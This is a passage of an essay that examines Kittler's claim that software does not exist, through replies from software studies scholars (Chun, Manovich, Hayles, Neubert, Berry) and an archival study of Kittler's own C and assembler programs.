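More plausibly, each switch connects to a few others, so a million switches have a few million connections. A million is the square root of a trillion, the number of possible interactions among a million switches. Conrad may therefore have meant the square root of all possible interactions, and Kittler may have taken it for the square root of the number of parts. Even on this more charitable reading, the chip uses only a few millionths of the interactions it would have if everything affected everything else, so there is still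 a real loss.

### Can only non-programmable machines keep up with nature?

Kittler infers that only computations on non-programmable machines could keep pace with "waves or beings". He treats the number of connections as "computing power as such", but this leaves out time, since a processor can reuse the same few connections.

To simulate a million stars that all attract one another, a program can work through the roughly 500 billion pairs one by one. At a billion pairs a second, it needs a little over eight minutes to move the stars forward by one step, and nearly six days for a thousand steps. Doubling the number of stars quadruples the work. This is slow, but the growth is polynomial, which Kittler counts as "reasonable time" when he discusses one-way functions. If the growth were exponential, a single extra star might double the work, and a faster computer would not help for long. By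 1986 astronomers could also cut the 500 billion calculations to some hundreds of millions on the same machines, with only a small loss of accuracy, by using a better program that treats distant groups of stars as single bodies.

Kittler could have made a stronger case from quantum physics, though it wouldn't have favoured machines without programs either. An exact description of fifty interacting particles with two states each can take 2 to the power of 50 numbers, about a thousand trillion, and each further particle doubles this. As far as anyone knows, ordinary computers have no general way to avoid this growth. A quantum computer, built from a different kind of part, could simulate such systems efficiently, but it is programmable too.

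The argument does show that a device built for one task can be much faster than a programmable one. A wind tunnel shows how air flows around a model wing without calculating anything, because it uses real air. To study a different wing, though, engineers have to build a different model. Kittler even quotes Conrad's concession that one can describe such a physical substrate "in algorithmic terms, by means of simulation". Conrad's point is about efficiency, because he is saying that the choice of hardware matters enormously for how well the machine works.

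Kittler says that on the machines he imagines, software as an "ever-feasible abstraction" would "not exist any more". By saying that software would disappear with future hardware, he concedes, apparently without noticing, that it exists on the hardware people have now, including the AT on which he typed the essay.

### Maximising noise

Ordinary chips already have some of the connectivity Kittler wants. Electrons diffuse between the transistor cells and tunnel through barriers that should stop them. Engineers minimize these effects because a stray interaction can turn a 1 into a 0. Kittler proposes the opposite, "maximizing noise", and says this would lead "back from IBM to Shannon". For Shannon, the least predictable message contains the most information, while Bennett's measure, developed at IBM, gives pure noise almost no value.

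Taken literally, this is bad advice. Shannon also showed that noise on a line reduces how much information gets through, and a chip whose parts disturbed one another as much as possible would give a different answer every time. Kittler probably means that engineers should use these interactions instead of suppressing them. But then the interactions would no longer be noise, because the result would have to depend on them in some regular way.

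Engineers had used real noise long before, at Turing's suggestion. The Ferranti Mark 1, delivered to the University of Manchester in 1951, had an instruction that fetched random digits from a built-in source of electrical noise. A program could then use these digits like any other data.

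## Replies from software studies: ENIAC, media files, cloud services and Kittler's own programs

Scholars in software studies, a field that formed in the 2000s, study programs as cultural and social objects. Kittler's essay was an obvious text for them to dispute, since he denies in it that software exists.

### How people separated software from ENIAC

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, in "On Software, or the Persistence of Visual Knowledge" (2004), agrees with Kittler that nobody can physically separate software from hardware. But she thinks people learned to treat software as a separate thing, and she describes how.

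Chun's history begins with ENIAC, an American computer from 1946. Its operators prepared it for each problem by plugging in cables and setting switches, in effect building a new machine every time. Chun says that in the 1940s "there literally was no software". This is slightly too strong, because the operators planned the wiring beforehand, and another team with its own ENIAC could have followed the same plan. But the plan was useless on any other kind of computer, and people had to carry it out by hand.

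Chun dates ENIAC's conversion to stored instructions to 1947. Programmers could then combine sixty ready-made instructions by setting switches. This was much quicker than plugging in cables, although the machine calculated more slowly. In 1949 the programmers of EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge, wrote "A100" to add the contents of memory location 100 to a running total, and EDSAC translated this into machine code. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out a similar notation, but he expected clerks to translate it.

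High-level languages let programmers run one program on different models of computer. Computer companies had to persuade their customers to accept this, though most people now assume it is a natural property of software. An hour of computer time cost far more than an hour of a programmer's time, and customers doubted that a compiler could write machine code as well as their best programmers. IBM promoted FORTRAN, a language for scientific work, while its competitor Remington Rand promoted languages closer to business English. Compilers needed more powerful computers, so promoting these languages also helped to sell hardware.

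Chun also writes about the people Kittler leaves out, an omission McWilliams complained about. Six women planned ENIAC's wiring and did much of it, and the army first hired ENIAC's women as "subprofessionals". In Chun's account, giving orders became programming when men began giving them to a machine instead of a "girl".

The last step was selling programs separately. In a later passage quoted in Public Seminar's *Wendy Chun on Software and the Machine* (2015), Chun writes that software "emerged as a thing" through commercialization. Christoph Neubert gives the best example in his chapter of Kaldrack and Leeker's essay collection *There is no Software, there are just Services* (2015). In the 1960s IBM supplied programs with its machines at no separate charge. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the company, partly over this bundling, and in June IBM announced separate prices for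 hardware, software and services. Yet during the case IBM told its staff not to discuss application programs apart from the machines, because its official position was that "hardware and software including programs are an indivisible product".

This is very close to Kittler's view, and it suited IBM, the world's largest computer company. Kittler thinks the industry insists that software is separate from hardware because it wants to sell licences. IBM's directive shows that a company could also have a commercial reason to deny the separation.

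Chun's history is a problem for the reduction claim. Changing ENIAC's task in 1946 meant rewiring it, while the user of Kittler's AT could change its task by typing two letters, and could do the same on a neighbour's AT. If only voltages counted, this difference would not be important. People created it with compilers, standards and price lists. Chun's history does not contradict the dependence claim, since every program in it needed a machine to run on.

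### Software and ideology

Chun calls software "a functional analog to ideology". She takes her definition of ideology from the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who held that ideology represents people's imaginary relation to their real conditions of existence. She says an operating system is similar because it shows the user a desktop and a recycling bin instead of transistors. The user knows there is no bin but acts as if there were one. Here Chun follows the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who thinks ideology lies in what people do more than in what they believe.

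This sounds like Kittler's concealment claim, but Kittler writes as if people who knew the machine would no longer be fooled. If Chun is right, knowledge won't help much, because users never believed in the bin. She says she isn't calling for a return to a time when people could see what they were doing. She also counts programmers as users, since they write their programs with other programs.

Chun thinks the analogy with ideology fails because software reveals things as well as hiding them. One of her examples is They Rule, a website where visitors can map the connections between the board members of powerful companies. She adds that reducing ideology to software would leave out the critique of power, which is the purpose of a theory of ideology.

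Her best example of concealment is Microsoft's Media Player. When someone played a CD, the program sent Microsoft information about the disc, and users had to change the default settings to stop this. The user was unaware of a fact about the program, which would be far easier to discover by reading the source code or watching what the program sent over the network than by tracing voltages.

In a 2010 discussion on Electronic Book Review, a speaker who is apparently Chun argued for studying software and hardware together, to avoid both "a parody" of Kittler's essay and the "corporate championing of software".

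### One photograph in three programs

In the short text *There is Only Software* (2011), Lev Manovich seems to say the exact opposite of Kittler. He expanded it in *Software Takes Command* (2013). He argues that what people call the properties of digital media are mostly things that programs let them do.

His example is the same photograph file opened in three programs. A phone's mail program might only display it. Picasa, a free Google program, can also crop it, correct red eyes or show it in black and white. In Photoshop, a professional editor, the user can replace colours, combine the photograph with others or make its outlines visible.

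The file stores the photograph as a long list of numbers. Suppose one dot has the values 200 for red, 100 for green and 50 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 255, which makes a brownish orange. To show the picture in black and white, a viewing program can combine the three numbers by a common formula and send the screen a grey of 124, without changing the values in the file. To find outlines, an editing program can subtract the brightness of each dot from that of its neighbour. If the next dot has a brightness of 120, the difference is 4 and the result is nearly black, but if it has a brightness of 30, the difference is 94 and a visible line appears. Any such change to a paper photograph would require a new print.

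In the 2011 text, Manovich concludes that digital media have no unique properties of their own for people who depend on application software. This goes too far, because what a user can do depends on the file as well as the program. If the camera had saved only the grey value 124, no program could work out that the dot was orange, because many colours produce the same grey. In the book, he repeats the strong claim in places, but he also says more carefully that the properties are not "solely" in the file.

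Neither the 2011 text nor the book's section with the same title mentions Kittler, although Kaldrack and Leeker treat the title as a provocation aimed at him. The two slogans are compatible. Manovich says "only software" to deny that being digital explains what people can do with a photograph, while Kittler denies that programs exist apart from machines. Kittler could accept Manovich's point about the photograph and add that Picasa and Photoshop are voltages too.

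Kittler and Manovich do disagree about what happens when software hides the computer's workings. For Kittler, each layer of software takes something away from the user. But the software that hides an image's data also makes the picture visible. Manovich points out that a high-definition image consists of more than six million colour values, and nobody who looked at those numbers would see a face.

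Public Seminar's *On Manovich* (2015) attributes such differences to training. Manovich looks at software as a programmer, while Chun studied systems engineering and Kittler wrote assembler, so they are more suspicious of what high-level software hides. Training explains these differences only in part, because Manovich's practical advice is close to Kittler's. Manovich ends the 2011 text by telling readers who want to escape the "prison-house" of software to stop downloading apps, learn to program and teach their students to do the same.

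### Hayles on what voltages mean

The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles looks at the levels between the voltages and the picture. In *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005), she borrows two terms from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. In his account, a sign joins a signifier, such as the sound of a word, to a signified, the concept the word stands for. Hayles proposes treating voltages as signifiers. The next level of code interprets them, and these interpretations are the signifieds, which become signifiers for the level above.

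Hayles says this idea is already implicit in Kittler, but it reverses the direction of his account, in which an opcode refers down to the hardware. In her version, voltages get their meaning from the levels above them.

A single byte shows why her version is better. On the AT, the pattern 0100 0001 can be the number 65, the letter A or an instruction to add 1 to one of the processor's registers. The voltages that store it are the same in all three cases, but the rest of the system uses them differently. Kittler could reply that the rest of the system is also voltages, but to explain why this byte is an A, he would have to say what the routine that reads it is for, which means describing a program.

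Hayles gives an example of a meaning that has outlasted its hardware. ASCII, the standard code for letters and other characters, still contains a pattern for ringing the bell on a teletype. Hardly anyone has a teletype now, but removing the pattern would be more trouble than it is worth.

She also argues that higher levels can tolerate ambiguity that the lowest level can't. The circuits must register either 1 or 0, but a spelling checker can take a word that isn't in its dictionary and suggest several others. In C++, which was developed from C, a programmer can define a general class called "shape", with circles and squares as types of shape. The instruction "draw" then does something different for each type, and the program can select the right routine while it is running. In written language, people can move a phrase from one context to another, and Hayles thinks code acquires something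 like this freedom only at this level. "Only" is an exaggeration, since programmers were already reusing tested routines from libraries in the 1950s.

Alan Shapiro, a media theorist who calls Kittler's approach to software the opposite of his own, draws a stronger claim from Hayles than she makes. In *Hayles on Writing and Software Code*, he says that software becomes to some degree "sovereign" from the handling of bits below it. But when he quotes her, he leaves out her sentence saying that every command must still pass through binary code. She also says that any formal system needs a platform, either a brain or a computer, before it can mean anything. She therefore accepts the dependence claim and still believes in software.

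In *Vector Theory*, David M. Berry (2026) applies Kittler's essay to AI language models, which produce text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights. Nobody wrote these weights by hand; an automatic training process adjusted them. Berry says that Kittler's voltages still carried symbols that someone could in principle read and trace through logic gates. He thinks the weights can't be read in this way because "there is nothing to read". Inside the model, a word like "justice" is a position in relation to "law", "revenge" and all the other words.

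Berry describes this as computation escaping from symbols altogether, which isn't true of the hardware. A chip stores each weight as a binary number and multiplies it using the same kind of logic gates that ran WordPerfect, so Kittler's reduction of software to voltages applies equally well to a language model. But WordPerfect's makers had source code and kept it from their customers, whereas a company that trains a language model can't look up what a weight means, because no programmer gave it a meaning. The concealment claim therefore fits language models badly, since it requires somebody who knows what the layers hide.

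Berry goes further and says this opacity is permanent. But he also reports that researchers have identified some circuits inside such models that carry out recognisable operations. They are a long way from reading a whole model, but if they can read parts of it, it is not completely opaque.

### Programs on other people's machines

Kittler's WordPerfect came on disks that the customer kept. By 2015 software companies were moving to subscriptions and to programs that run in the cloud. Kaldrack and Leeker sum up this change in their title, which rewrites both Kittler and Manovich. They say that the user's device now merely gives access to services. Against Kittler, they also suggest that there may be no stand-alone hardware either, because machines have always come with programs, support and training. They admit that their slogan is "inadmissibly simplified".

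Neubert's chapter supports that admission. Companies were already renting out computing in the 1960s through time-sharing, which was also the purpose of the protected MIT system described earlier. A customer rented a terminal and paid for processor time, connection time and storage. Neubert thinks the boxed software Kittler was writing about may have been a transitional phase between two periods in which computing was sold as a service.

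Neubert also distinguishes between companies that rent out a program that still runs on the customer's computer and companies that run the program on their own servers and send the customer only the results. Photoshop, one of the volume's main examples, worked the first way in 2015, although subscribers who stopped paying could no longer use it.

The second arrangement makes the concealment claim much stronger than it was in 1992. Someone who bought WordPerfect had all of its machine code and could, with enough patience, work out what it did. When a program runs on a distant server, even an expert in assembler has no machine code to examine. Publishing the source code would help less than it did with Minix, because a user can't easily check that the server is running the published version. The company can also change the program overnight or withdraw it. According to Kaldrack and Leeker,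 one contributor, Jussi Parikka, describes users as giving up control over their communication and even their identities. His version of the slogan is that there are no services, "just vouchers" for access to them.

But the user is shut out because another company owns the machine and sets the terms, not because layers of software hide a machine on the user's desk. The cloud also counts against Kittler's claim that software is tied to its machine, since a data centre operator can move a running program from one server to another, usually without the customer noticing.

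### Kittler as a programmer

Kittler was writing software when he published the essay, and he continued to for the rest of his life. His computers and hard drives are now in the German Literature Archive in Marbach. In *Friedrich Kittler's Digital Legacy*, Susanne Holl (2017) searched the more than 1.5 million files on them with a tool made for indexing the estate.

She found no files by Kittler last changed between 1980 and 1988, but she found 83 text files from 1989 that belong to six of his essays. From this and other evidence she concludes that he bought his first PC in 1989, though the archive had not yet indexed all his floppy disks. He had finished *Discourse Networks* in 1981, so his theory of media did not come from using a personal computer, as the historian Claus Pias had suggested. Kittler knew about chips before 1989, because he had built a synthesizer and later an audio device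 with Intel processors.

Kittler began programming almost at once. A journal of his computer troubles records a "fatal error" at ten in the evening on 11 August 1989, while he was compiling a C program called TRIGMARK.C, short for "Trigramm Markov". Such a program counts three-word sequences to estimate the next word from the previous two. He knew the method from Shannon's work on information. Other programs drew fractals or calculated well-known mathematical functions. He named one TSCHEBY.C after the mathematician Chebyshev, shortening the name to fit the eight-letter limit he complains about in the essay.

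Holl looks most closely at EULER.C, which survives in versions from September 1990 to July 2011, a few months before Kittler's death. The C code only reads the number of repetitions from the user and prints the result. The mathematics is in a separate assembler file. A 1998 version of that file has 56 lines of instructions and concerns a generalised form of the Euler-Mascheroni constant. To approximate the ordinary constant, one adds 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/n, then subtracts the natural logarithm of n. For n = 10 this gives 0.626, for n = 1,000 it gives 0.578, and the values approach 0.5772.

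Kittler also taught this kind of programming. In the summer of 1992, the year of the essay, he announced a colloquium in Bochum on literature and computer science. Later, in Berlin, he regularly spent two of his eight weekly teaching hours on computers. A 1994 course on graphics in C began as a crash course in the language, and classes in assembler followed.

Holl calls it a paradox that Kittler denied the existence of software "while passionately producing it". The charge is fair against his claim that software reduces to voltages in hardware. Kittler named his programs, corrected them and kept them for two decades, while moving from DOS to Linux and replacing his computers several times. When he opened EULER.C in 2011, he must have thought it was in some sense the program he had begun in 1990, even though the computer and its voltages were different.

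The paradox disappears on the weaker readings. If programs exist only in hardware, and layers of software hide that hardware, it makes sense to learn the language closest to the chip. Holl says that Kittler valued assembler because it was fast, avoided the compiler and used only commands built into the processor. He also loved watching a program run step by step in a debugger. Niebisch calls this practice "close writing" and sees it as a way of doing media theory by writing code. This seems to best explain why Kittler programmed as he did.

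But Kittler still relied on layers of software. He used C for the parts of EULER that users interacted with, and he needed an operating system, an editor and an assembler for the rest. Even assembler hides some of what the processor does. On an Intel chip, a single logarithm instruction starts a longer routine stored inside the processor, which the programmer can't normally read or change. Assembler also ties a program to one family of processors, and Holl thinks Kittler's solution is hardly one to recommend today.

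It didn't reach many people in the 1990s either. Kittler had wanted all his advanced students to overcome their "computer illiteracy", but according to Holl the group soon shrank to a small elite, nearly all of them men. Chun quotes Mildred Koss, who programmed the early UNIVAC computer and thought that if everyone had kept working in machine code, programming would have remained limited to a few "high priests of computing".
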